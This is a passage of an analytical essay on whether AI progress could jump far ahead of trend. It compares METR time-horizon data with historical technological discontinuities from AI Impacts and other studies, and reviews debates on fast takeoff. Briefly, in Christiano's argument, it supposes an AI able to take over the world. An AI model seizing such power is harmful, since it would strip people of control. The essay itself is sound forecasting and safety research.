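The scores on Anthropic's index are more useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and favours a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

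METR's figure puts a rough upper limit on the jump. If scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before for a year, they made 1.9 years of progress at the old rate. If all the extra progress came from one model, that model was about 11 months early. The limit would be about five months using the figure for all developers, 1.4, and almost two years using the top of METR's interval, 2.8. But the unreleased models suggest that the faster progress continued after Mythos, in which case the jump was smaller.

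Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, which was also above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored eight points less about two months earlier. dprkay puts the recent rate on Anthropic's version of the index at 29 points a year. If a point on Epoch's index is worth about the same, eight points are a little over three months of progress, so Fable 5.2 was about one month early. At roughly half that rate, which is closer to the pace before October 2025, it was about four months early.

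So no model since 2023 was clearly a year or more ahead of the trend. A few may have been several months ahead, and Mythos is the most likely to have been further ahead than that. A jump of three or four months could easily go unnoticed in the data, and so could a disappointing model.

### What a ten-year jump would mean for AI

At 3.6 months per doubling, ten years contains about 33 doublings:

**120 months ÷ 3.6 = 33.3 doublings, and 2^33.3 ≈ 11 billion**

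A new model would need a time horizon about ten billion times as long as the previous model's to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The table shows the time horizons that smaller jumps from 27 hours would produce, counting 40 hours as a working week and 2,000 as a working year.

| Size of jump | Increase in horizon | New horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 54 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 7 working weeks |
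| 2 years | 100 times | 1.4 working years |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 14 working years |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 1,400 working years |
| 10 years | 11 billion times | about 150 million working years |

The last two rows mean very little, because nobody can be timed on a task that takes 1,400 years, let alone 150 million. Even at the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, a ten-year jump would require a roughly 400,000-fold increase. METR's series also begins in 2019, so a ten-year jump would be longer than the whole record.

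The metal pellets of 1957 counted for only 35 years of progress because the trend before them was also steep. On METR's trend, their 645-fold gain would count for less than three years. A 2,250-fold gain, like that of the first atomic bombs over chemical explosives, would count for three years and four months instead of thousands of years. It would move AI from tasks that take a person a few days to tasks that take about 30 years, but would still fall far short of the historical cutoff.

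Smaller jumps could also matter a great deal. A model that arrived one year early would handle seven-week projects when its predecessor could manage only three or four days' work. Companies and governments might have planned to spend that year testing safeguards on models of intermediate ability, and those models would never exist. The ten-year cutoff was reasonable for bridges and ships, whose records took decades to double, but it is far too high for AI. A cutoff of about a year would be more useful, reported with the factor by which the new model beats the old one.

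Time horizons on METR's tasks may not be a good measure of what AI can do at work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and METR finds that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon on real work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

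The extrapolated figures in that comparison were estimated from a general index, not measured directly, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if real work does follow a slower trend, the same leap in ability counts as a bigger jump. For example, if horizons on real work doubled only once a year, a tenfold leap would put a model more than three years ahead of the trend instead of one.

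## What the jumps have in common

Just over half of the 88 jumps that AI Impacts measured were records for the size of a ship or the height of a structure, and 18 of its 38 trends had no jump. If we knew what makes a trend prone to jumps, we could check whether AI progress has the same property. The cases offer some hints, but nearly every pattern in them has exceptions.

### Features, performance and value

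AI Impacts sorted its metrics by subject. Technical metrics measure basic physical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator. Product metrics concern things people use, such as ships and cotton gins. A few metrics cover a whole industry, such as total book production, or society at large, such as deaths from syphilis.

It also sorted them by how close they come to the purpose of the activity. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is a good property that is far from the whole purpose. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, roughly measures what the activity is for. A value proxy, such as the price of books or explosive power per dollar, also accounts for costs.

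| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

The 22 metrics that were not product features averaged 0.7 jumps each. The two jumps in product performance came from Whitney's cotton gin and the Fairey Delta 2 aeroplane, and neither was larger than 25 years. The three value proxies had none, though Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed some.

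Broad measures of AI are most like performance proxies. A chess rating covers nearly everything people want from a chess program, and METR's time horizon is meant to measure how much work a model can do. A score on a narrow set of puzzles is more like a feature, since hardly anyone uses a model to solve those puzzles. If the pattern holds for AI, jumps should be more common on narrow tests than on broad ones.

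### How much of the difference is real?

All 73 jumps in product features come from five subjects: the height of structures, the size of ships, crossings of the Atlantic, altitude and bridge spans. Only 48 events produced these jumps, because many events count more than once. The Empire State Building, for example, counts as a jump in all four height records. The high average may therefore reflect ships and towers more than product features in general.

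Selection may also explain part of the difference. Grace warns that two kinds of metric could have equally many jumps, but outsiders might spot them more easily in one kind. Anyone can see that the Great Eastern was enormous and suggest ship size, while only a specialist would notice a jump in some property of a crystal. The collection would then contain product features that were suggested because they jumped, alongside a more ordinary sample of technical metrics.

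The series also differ greatly in length. Some of the height records start in 10,000 BC, while the ImageNet results cover only three annual contests, which left almost no chance of finding a jump.

Noisy data does not seem to explain why product features had more jumps per trend than the other metrics. Grace judged 20 of the 88 jumps to be robust, and 17 of those were in product features. That is about 1.1 robust jumps per trend for product features, compared with 0.14 for the other metrics, a slightly wider gap than for all 88 jumps.

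I think some of the difference is real, because makers can push one feature to an extreme more easily if they accept that other things will get worse. The Great Eastern was huge but lost money, and the Paris Gun gave up accuracy and payload for range. Overall performance is much harder to improve this way, because it includes most of what the makers would have to give up.

Another possible reason, which Grace suggested in 2015, is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation, since explosive power per kilogram jumped while explosive power per dollar, which mattered more, apparently did not. But physicists badly wanted superconductors that worked at higher temperatures, and after 1973 they found no improvement for 13 years, then made a large jump. So effort probably smooths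 progress only where there are small improvements to find.

Some of the other clusters are hard to interpret. Most jumps happened after 1800, but the data are also much better for that period. Seven of the nine events since 1900 with robust jumps happened by 1960, so there is no obvious sign that jumps are becoming more common. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This comparison is partly circular, since a big enough jump can change the apparent shape of a trend.

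### Likely causes of the ten largest cases

The ten events with large, robust jumps had different causes. The table roughly groups the events by cause. "Extreme object" means that somebody was willing to pay for something far beyond what others were building.

| Event | Most likely cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Extreme object | Early use of stone on a colossal scale |
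| Great Eastern | Extreme object | Iron hull |
| Paris Gun | Extreme object | War |
| First Atlantic cable | Threshold: distance | One persistent backer |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | Threshold: range | A large cash prize |
| Intercontinental missile | Threshold: range | The speed needed for that range |
| Atomic bomb | New physics | Critical mass, a huge budget |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | New physics | A new class of materials |
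| Second Atlantic cable | None of these | A very poor first cable |
| George Washington Bridge | None of these | Heavy demand, a new design theory |

The second cable fits none of the three causes because the first had already crossed the ocean. The second produced a jump mainly because it worked properly and the first had not.

The George Washington Bridge is harder to classify. New York's suburbs and car traffic were growing, and the public wanted more roads and bridges. According to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the new Port of New York Authority moved quickly to design them. Ammann's 1924 design had a tower close to each shore, so the width of the Hudson largely determined the span, which was more than twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge's.

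Ammann's design also relied on an unproven theory that the weight of a long deck would itself resist movement. Engineers usually stiffened the decks of long suspension bridges with trusses, which made a span about 60 times as long as it was thick. Ammann left the trusses out, and Grace reports a ratio of about 350 to 1 for the finished bridge. Its builders were paying for a valuable crossing rather than a record, though one could call the bridge an extreme object.

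None of the three causes reliably produces a jump. For example, Korzekwa (2022) points out in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Steamships could by then travel far enough to make the crossing, but passing a threshold like this produces a large jump only if the new technology is already far better than the old one.

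New physics has a similarly mixed record. Grace found that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps, and the laser made light in a completely different way without causing a jump. Governments have also paid for extreme objects such as enormous particle accelerators, but AI Impacts found that accelerator energies rose smoothly.

### When a trend speeds up

Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 with at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of any kind, so at least 14 of those 20 had a sharp change of pace, compared with at most one of the 18 without a jump. Grace concluded that somebody who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, but described the count as quick and in need of checking.

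Part of the connection comes from the rules, since AI Impacts measured the first two fast records against the slow past. If progress speeds up and then stays steady, the first fast record will appear early by:

**size of jump in years = (new rate ÷ old rate − 1) × years between records**

Suppose progress becomes three times as fast and records come every five years. The first record at the new pace will be ten years ahead of the old trend and will count as a jump, even if nobody has built anything extraordinary. A sharp increase in pace will therefore nearly always produce a jump, unless records are very close together. But under these rules a jump does not have to mean that the pace changed, because a single extreme record can also produce one.

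Four of the clearest changes of pace are:

| Record | Average growth before | Average growth after | Period of faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 1964–65 |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 1955–65 |
| Light intensity | 0.4% a year | 90% a year | 1943–2008 |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | after 1986 |

### Jet cars and supersonic aeroplanes

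Until 1963, every car that held the land speed record had an engine that drove its wheels. In September 1963 Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a car pushed directly by a jet engine. The record was at first unofficial because the car had only three wheels and the engine did not drive them. In December 1964 the governing bodies agreed to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. So the series shows a change of pace partly because officials decided to accept jet cars.

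AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of ten years or more when it fits a single straight line to the whole history. It finds four jumps, of 12 to 25 years, when the history is divided into several straight trends. Progress became about 90 times as fast in 1964 and 1965, but the two jumps from those years were only 12 and 13 years because the records came so close together that each raised the top speed only a little.

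The old rate of 1.8 mph a year was also unusually low. AI Impacts counts the 24 years from 1939 and the 27 years from 1970 as plateaus.

The speedup in airspeed records began with a clearer jump. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 mph to 1,132 mph, 19 years early at the old rate. AI Impacts' average of 129 mph a year for the later period seems to include this gain. Without it, the record rose by roughly 100 mph a year until 1965, about six times as fast as before. Even at that rate, the Fairey Delta 2's record came more than two years early, so it was a jump as well as the start of a faster trend.

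### Brighter light

Light intensity is the power light delivers per unit area. For most of history, the most intense light was focused sunlight, and no lens can make sunlight more intense than it is at the surface of the Sun. Burning magnesium and then electric arc lamps produced more intense light than crudely focused sunlight. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* estimates that the record doubled only about every 180 years between 424 BC and 1943.

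Manhattan Project scientists needed very bright flashes to photograph the explosions that would compress plutonium in a bomb. They surrounded high explosives with argon gas, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 K, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 K for earlier sources. The flash was around 45 times as intense as the best arc lamp in the data, which is about five and a half doublings, or 1,000 years of progress at the old rate. Grace did not consider the jump robust because there were few earlier records.

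Lasers followed in 1960. Ordinary hot sources give off light in all directions, but a laser produces highly organised light that can be concentrated into short pulses and tiny spots. Lasers did not count as a jump, because AI Impacts compared them with the trend since the arc lamp of 1936, which the argon flash had made much steeper. But for the first fifteen years of lasers, the record doubled every four months by AI Impacts' estimate, or every six months by Korzekwa's.

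AI Impacts gives the average growth after 1943 as 190% a year. It probably meant multiplication by 1.9 each year, which is 90% growth and matches Grace's figure.

The jump and the faster growth had different causes here. Hot light sources like the argon flash hardly improved over the next sixty years, and nearly all the later progress came from lasers. A forecaster who saw the flash in 1943 and expected rapid progress would have been right mostly by luck.

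Neither invention was meant to set a record for intensity. The Manhattan Project wanted enough light for photographs, and most of the work that led to the laser was about atomic physics. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought that somebody could have built one by about 1930. This history supports Grace's suggestion that jumps are more likely in metrics that few people are trying to improve.

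### Why a change of pace may matter more for takeoff

A jump gives a technology a fixed lead over its old trend, while a lasting increase in pace gives it a lead that keeps growing. Suppose AI ability doubles every year. If a jump puts AI two years ahead of that trend and the old pace then resumes, AI stays two years ahead. If AI ability instead starts doubling every four months, it will be two years ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead after five.

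A lasting acceleration directly affects takeoff speed because it changes the pace of progress, while a jump only removes part of the distance. AI's trend is so steep that a jump equal to ten years of progress is barely conceivable, but the trend can still become steeper.

A jump and a faster trend also give different kinds of warning. On a faster trend, each record may be only somewhat better than the last, so people can study systems of intermediate ability. But they need several records to distinguish a new pace from one lucky result, and plans based on the old trend become more out of date in the meantime.

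How much a change of pace matters depends on how long it lasts. Lasers improved for decades, but the burst in land speed ended within a few years, and the burst in pyramid heights within about a century. AI Impacts also counts a 46-year plateau in structure heights, starting in 1963. Applying Grace's advice to expect more fast progress after a jump therefore requires estimating how much room for improvement is left. Even a short burst could be important for AI, since two years of growth at METR's latest doubling time would increase the time horizon a hundredfold.

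### Poor first versions and fast improvement

Korzekwa looked for patterns in a narrower group of advances, those that gave people an important new capability. The clearest pattern he found is that the first version nearly always has little practical use, with the atomic bomb as the main exception. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

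Korzekwa's explanation is that people reach a milestone most easily by concentrating on the one thing it requires. To get a bomber across the ocean, its builders needed range and could give up almost everything else. Similarly, Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while his competitors tried more practical designs that were harder to get right.

This also explains how a poor first version can be a large jump. Alcock and Brown's flight was 351 years ahead of the previous trend in speed, but it was far from a practical passenger service. A metric that tracks one feature can jump with the first success, while a measure of overall value rises only with later improvements.

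Korzekwa's second pattern is that progress speeds up after a major advance. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. One explanation is that a first version leaves many easy improvements to make, and people learn more once they can build and use it. Korzekwa doubts that this can explain accelerations lasting many decades.

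The clearest exception is computer hardware, which kept improving at a steady rate through several changes of technology. Telecommunications is a less clear case. Its performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, but Korzekwa notes that a single accelerating curve also fits the whole history, so fibre may have continued an existing acceleration.

Korzekwa also found that rapid progress often comes before a major advance. For example, the argon flash preceded the laser, and a much better treatment for syphilis preceded penicillin. He considers this pattern weaker, and suggests it may simply reflect that nearly all technology was accelerating between 1700 and 2000. One of his examples is also doubtful. He dates the Haber process for making fertiliser to 1920, after two rival processes of 1910 and 1912, but a German factory was already using it in 1913.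 High-temperature superconductors are a clear counterexample, because they followed a long standstill.

His last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. The engineers of the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals would travel along it, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail completely. The teams competing to fly the Atlantic, however, do not seem to have disagreed about anything major.

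Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong. Most of his examples began as candidates for AI Impacts' collection, so they don't independently support its findings. A reader objected that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed without jumps, and that AI might do the same. Korzekwa thought this was basically right. His sample favours inventions with a recognisable first version, and there may be no clear first version of an AI that transforms the world. He added that the sample did include penicillin and the Haber process, though neither turned out to be a jump.

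It can also be unclear which version was first. Another reader pointed out that the steam engine could date from Thomas Newcomen's engine or from ancient devices, a difference of millennia. A third thought that steam fitted Korzekwa's pattern well, since the machines before Newcomen's were nearly useless and his was practical only for pumping water out of coal mines. Both comments seem right. Steam fits the pattern well, but the claim that the first version is poor is hard to disprove if one can always count an earlier, worse machine as the first.

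If AI follows these patterns, Korzekwa expects important new abilities to appear first in rather poor systems, which people will then improve very quickly. He makes an exception for a project like the Manhattan Project. If a government spends billions of dollars developing a system, the first version might already be good enough to pose a major global risk.

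## How often jumps occur, and what rate that implies for AI

AI Impacts' data give an AI metric a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in the next ten years if we count past jumps per year, or an 82% chance if we count them per new record. Neither is a sensible forecast, and the gap between them comes mostly from how often AI sets records.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress in its 38 trends. These jumps came from 63 events. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, and Grace judged 14 of those to be robust. The 14 robust jumps came from ten events and occurred in 12 trends. The Pyramid of Djoser caused three of them, and the Great Eastern and the first non-stop Atlantic flight caused two each.

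### Four rates from the same jumps

AI Impacts expresses the frequency of large, robust jumps in four ways:

| Measured against | All trends | Trends with at least one such jump |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 32% had one | not applicable |
| Years | 0.1% per trend per year | 0.2% |
| New records | 1.4% of records | 4.9% |
| Progress | 14% of all progress | 38% |

The record for the longest bridge span shows how one jump can produce such different rates. The George Washington Bridge is the only large, robust jump among about 20 records set between 27 BC and 1998, so it makes up 5% of the records. One jump in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.05% a year, but the rate is 0.6% a year if the count starts in 1826. The bridge also added 1,651 of the 6,427 feet that the record gained over the whole period, which is 26% of the progress, or 15% on a logarithmic scale.

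The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a short series counts as much as a long one. The superconductor series had one large, robust jump in 82 years, or 1.2% a year. Averaged over all 38 trends, that one jump would account for about a third of the 0.1% yearly rate.

The alternative is to add up all the jumps and divide by all the years. AI Impacts gets 0.02% a year this way, and warns that thousands of years of poor data heavily influence the result. The figure seems to cover all 88 jumps, because the series add up to roughly 400,000 years and 88 jumps over that period gives about 0.02% a year. Nearly all of those years belong to the altitude series, which begins with stones thrown about 350,000 years ago. For the 14 large, robust jumps alone, the same method gives about 0.003% a year. Stone Age data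 is a poor guide to AI, so the average of 0.1% is the better estimate, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Forecasts for one AI metric

Suppose that some AI metric gets a new record every month. The chance of at least one large, robust jump is then:

**chance = 1 − (1 − rate)^(number of years or records)**

If the chance of a jump is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 1%. If each new record has a 1.4% chance of being a jump and there are twelve records a year, the chance of at least one jump is 16% in a single year and 82% over a decade.

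The two rates, 0.1% per year and 1.4% per record, would agree for a trend that set a record every 14 years. Many of the historical trends set records roughly that often. An AI metric with monthly records sets them about 170 times as often, so the two rates give different forecasts for it.

The forecast based on records is very hard to believe. It gives a model released a month after the last one the same chance of a jump equal to a century of progress as a bridge or ship that followed years of change in materials, methods and demand. A company could also double the number of records by releasing half-finished versions, without making a large jump any more likely. The yearly rate has the opposite fault, because it treats a year of AI research in 2026 like a year of cathedral building in 1300, when far fewer people were trying to break the record.

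Measuring against progress avoids both problems. Grace describes the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large, robust jump. That is close to what people want to know about takeoff, whether AI will pass a particular level, such as AGI, in one jump. The 14% still depends on where each series starts and ends, but not on how often people publish results. The 32% can't be used to predict dates, because the histories behind it last from a few years to many thousands.

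None of these rates can be applied literally to AI's fastest metrics. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a century contains 333 doublings, so a large jump would multiply the time horizon by about 10^100. A more sensible measure is the factor by which each of the ten events beat the previous record. These factors range from 1.9 for the George Washington Bridge to more than 2,000 for the atomic bomb, with a median of a little over five. Factors for different quantities, such as temperature and speed, are not strictly comparable, but a jump by the median factor would put METR's time horizon about nine months ahead of its trend.

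### The ten events on exponential trends

The choice of curve also affects the number of large jumps. AI Impacts measured three of the ten events against exponential trends and the other seven against straight lines. The right-hand column below shows those seven recalculated against exponential trends, using the same data and start and end points. The recalculated figures are not AI Impacts' published ones.

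| Event | Published jump (years) | Exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 8,500 | already exponential |
| Atomic bomb | about 7,000 | already exponential |
| Great Eastern | 416 | already exponential |
| First Atlantic cable | 2,085 | 203 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 351 | 101 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | 61 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 54 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 140 | 34 |
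| R-7 missile | about 500 | 28 |
| Second Atlantic cable | 1,335 | 12 |

All ten events remain jumps of at least ten years, but only five remain large. The Atlantic flight barely qualifies as large, and would not have qualified if Alcock and Brown had averaged two knots less. The share of trends with a large, robust jump falls from 32% to 24%, or to 18% without the flight.

This test is harsh because an exponential is not always the better curve. Superconducting temperatures were rising more and more slowly before 1986, and the trend behind the R-7 missile covers only 1937 to 1945, which is too short to establish an exponential. In their working figures, the researchers gave the exponential a weight of between 20% (for the missile) and 48% (for the Paris Gun). The weighted average of the two results stays above 100 years for all seven events, but only just for the bridge (101) and the superconductor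 (103). Multiplying the weighted results together instead of adding them, which gives less influence to a single huge number, lowers those two to 92 and 85 years.

A fair count of large jumps is between five and ten. The Paris Gun is a weak example whichever curve one uses, because its data omit weather balloons.

### How the sample was put together

Because AI Impacts picked trends that looked discontinuous, its rates are probably too high for technology in general. A project member pointed out in a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* (Sempere, 2020) that the researchers had dropped the weaker suggestions after a brief look. The 32% is the share of the remaining strong candidates that contained a large, robust jump.

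The researchers never finished examining about fifty of the suggestions. If none of those contained a large, robust jump, the share of suggestions with one would fall from 32% to about 14%. Neither figure measures how common such jumps are among technologies in general.

In 2018 AI Impacts thought that jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare in natural and desirable metrics. Many of the early suggestions for jumps had turned out to be cases of smooth progress, and Grace had taken this as a sign that there were few jumps to find. The researchers later came across many jumps where they weren't especially looking, and by 2020 Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than AI Impacts had thought, "though still not that common".

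Grouping related trends by subject does not lower the share with a large, robust jump. The 38 trends belong to 21 subjects, nine of which had such a jump. If we also merge the three Atlantic subjects into one, the share is seven out of 19, or 37%, slightly more than the 32% for trends. Some of the smooth subjects, such as particle accelerators and telecommunications, also contributed several trends each, so grouping reduces the number of smooth cases too.

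The merging shows how little data there is. Even if the 19 subjects were a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 62%.

Missing data can hide real jumps as well as create false ones. For seven trends, Grace and the other researchers mostly checked only whether one event could have been a jump, usually because figures were too hard to find. They found no jumps in these seven trends. Excluding them raises the share to 39%.

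Grace's judgement of which jumps were robust affects the number of events much more than the number of trends. Grace rejected 25 of the 39 large jumps. Accepting them all would raise the number of events from ten to 29, but the number of trends only from 12 to 15, because most of the rejected jumps were in trends that also had a robust one.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. In their notes, the researchers mark the Pyramid of Djoser as a clear departure from its trend, but also say that it does not look like a clear jump, because the data are old and sparse. Sempere, on the other hand, complains that the standard is too strict because it excludes the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

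### Costs that nobody chose for their jumps

A better estimate would come from trends collected for another reason. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They took whatever records they could find, without regard to jumps, and kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly been falling.

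They tested how well a simple forecaster would have done. At each date in the past, the forecaster takes the average yearly percentage fall in cost over the previous five years and assumes that it will continue. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened. They treated each technology as a random walk, in which every year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If the shocks are independent, the forecaster's errors should grow like this:

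**expected squared error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)**

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past changes used, which is five here. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend.

The real squared errors were about twice as large, apparently because one good year tends to follow another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors fitted the expected pattern well, and they found little evidence that extreme surprises were more common than expected. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

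The results also help to explain why steep trends rarely jump ahead by many years' worth of progress. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year, with typical shocks of about 15%. Ten extra years of progress in one year would require a shock nearly seven times the typical size, which should practically never happen. Aluminium became only 2% cheaper each year, with typical shocks of 8%. Ten extra years of progress would require a shock only two and a half times the typical size, which ordinary fluctuations should produce about once every 160 years.

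Technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks, roughly in proportion. For the fastest ones, a typical shock equaled a little over nine months of progress. If AI followed the same pattern, it would be a year or more ahead of its trend in about one year out of ten, and ten years ahead essentially never. This extrapolates far beyond the sample, because METR's time horizon grows far faster than any cost in the sample fell. The lead could also build up over several models instead of arriving with one.

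The 53 cost series cover about 1,000 years in total. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, we should expect about one large jump among them, so finding none would prove very little. At its rate of 1.4% per record, we should expect about seven, even if only half of the yearly figures were new lows. A technology that usually gets 7% cheaper each year would have to become about a thousand times cheaper in one year to make a large jump, and seven such drops would have ruined the fit. This is a good reason to distrust the rate per record for any metric that people update often.

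However, this sample has its own bias. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that failed a statistical test for improvement, and that test removes slow, smooth trends with one huge jump, which are what AI Impacts was looking for. Suppose a product becomes 1% cheaper in 14 years out of 15, and its cost falls by 64% in the remaining year. That fall puts the product a century ahead of its trend, but it would narrowly fail the test because nearly all of the improvement came in one year.

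The test probably excluded few technologies with jumps. The 13 technologies that failed it include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose costs had no clear downward trend. A more serious limitation is that 39 of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals, mostly with fewer than 20 years of data. These are established products, so their costs are weak evidence of what happens when a completely new kind of technology arrives.

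### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere's sample covers new technologies much better, but it relies far more on opinion. He took 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters, from a list of histories on Wikipedia, reasoning that its editors had not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever progressed abruptly. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

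He used a looser standard than AI Impacts. He guessed that about a third of the 12, or four of the 50 technologies, would count as large and robust on closer study. That is 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. AI Impacts' figure was 32%.

Three of the 12 (aviation, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA) look like first appearances, which AI Impacts excluded from its collection. The transistor is also doubtful. Sempere's candidate is the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips, but a reader pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Without these four, the rate of big jumps falls from 24% to 16%.

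To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology with a big jump took to produce it, counting from 1750 or from the beginning of the technology, whichever came later. The average was 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. Since only about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump, the overall rate is 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but partly by luck, because Sempere counts from 1750 at the earliest, while some of AI Impacts' series include thousands of years in which hardly anything happened. Counting from the first mention of each technology instead raises Sempere's average to 1,055 years.

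He then adjusted the estimate for AI to a 30% chance that it ever has a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance per year. Together these imply about a 5% chance over a decade. He admits that the adjustment was not principled. He made it partly because OpenAI's language model GPT-3, then new, might have been a jump, but several readers replied that it had continued the existing trend.

### One chance in twenty?

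A year later the same numbers came up in a debate about AI, published as *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assumed for the sake of argument that 5% of technologies make a sudden leap with great consequences, and used that as the starting estimate for AI. Sempere objected that the rate of big jumps in his sample was much higher.

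Sempere and Shah can both be right, as readers of the debate pointed out. Sempere's 24% is the chance of a big jump at some time in a technology's history, while Shah asked about a jump at one particular point, when AI reaches roughly human ability. A technology could easily jump in its early decades and then pass that point smoothly.

In AI Impacts' sample, 14% of progress came in large, robust jumps. Such jumps occurred in 32% of its trends, about four times the 8% rate among Sempere's technologies. If the share of progress made in these jumps is lower by the same factor, AI has about a 3.5% chance of reaching a given level of ability in one.

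That is close to Shah's 5%, but the calculation is crude because it compares trends with whole technologies and depends on Sempere's guess that closer study would confirm a third of his big jumps. If all 12 were confirmed, the result would be about 10%. Anything from 1% to 15% would be defensible for an ordinary technology we knew nothing else about.

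## Whether AI belongs in this reference class

The range of 1% to 15% is a starting point for someone who knows only that AI is a technology. Anyone who thinks a jump is much more likely than that needs a reason to think AI is unusual. In February 2018, Grace and Christiano each published a list of possible reasons, and neither found them convincing. Grace acknowledged that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject did expect a sudden takeoff.

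Christiano argues that people nearly always have a slightly worse version of a technology before they have a very good one. Before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world in months, somebody should build one that could transform it in years, so the stronger system would arrive in a world that was already changing fast. The incentive to invest makes this more likely. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that earned enormous profits.

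Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as the best counterexample, but thought there were special reasons for it in physics. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

In 2018 AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", though it later searched for them and found more than it had expected. The lower the base rate, the stronger a reason we need to expect a jump from AI. Suppose some feature of AI multiplies the odds of a jump by five. If the base rate is 0.5%, the chance rises to about 2.5%, which most people would still ignore. If the base rate is 5%, it rises to about 21%.

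### From apes to humans

The oldest argument for treating AI as an exception comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft. Yudkowsky says chimps have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their impact. If a small change in design had such a large effect once, AI researchers might stumble on a similar change.

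AI Impacts and Christiano both reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for technological skill, and that early humans may have been only slightly better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. Somebody breeding apes for technological skill could probably have produced a chimp-sized brain that was like a human's but somewhat worse. AI Impacts also suspects that much of human success comes from language, which lets groups accumulate knowledge, rather than from cleverer individuals.

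This reply fits the historical cases fairly well, since jumps seem to be more common in things that nobody is trying hard to improve. But Yudkowsky objects that it only shows that AI could develop differently from human intelligence. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also do nuclear physics. So some fairly small change must make a mind much more general, whatever evolution selected for.

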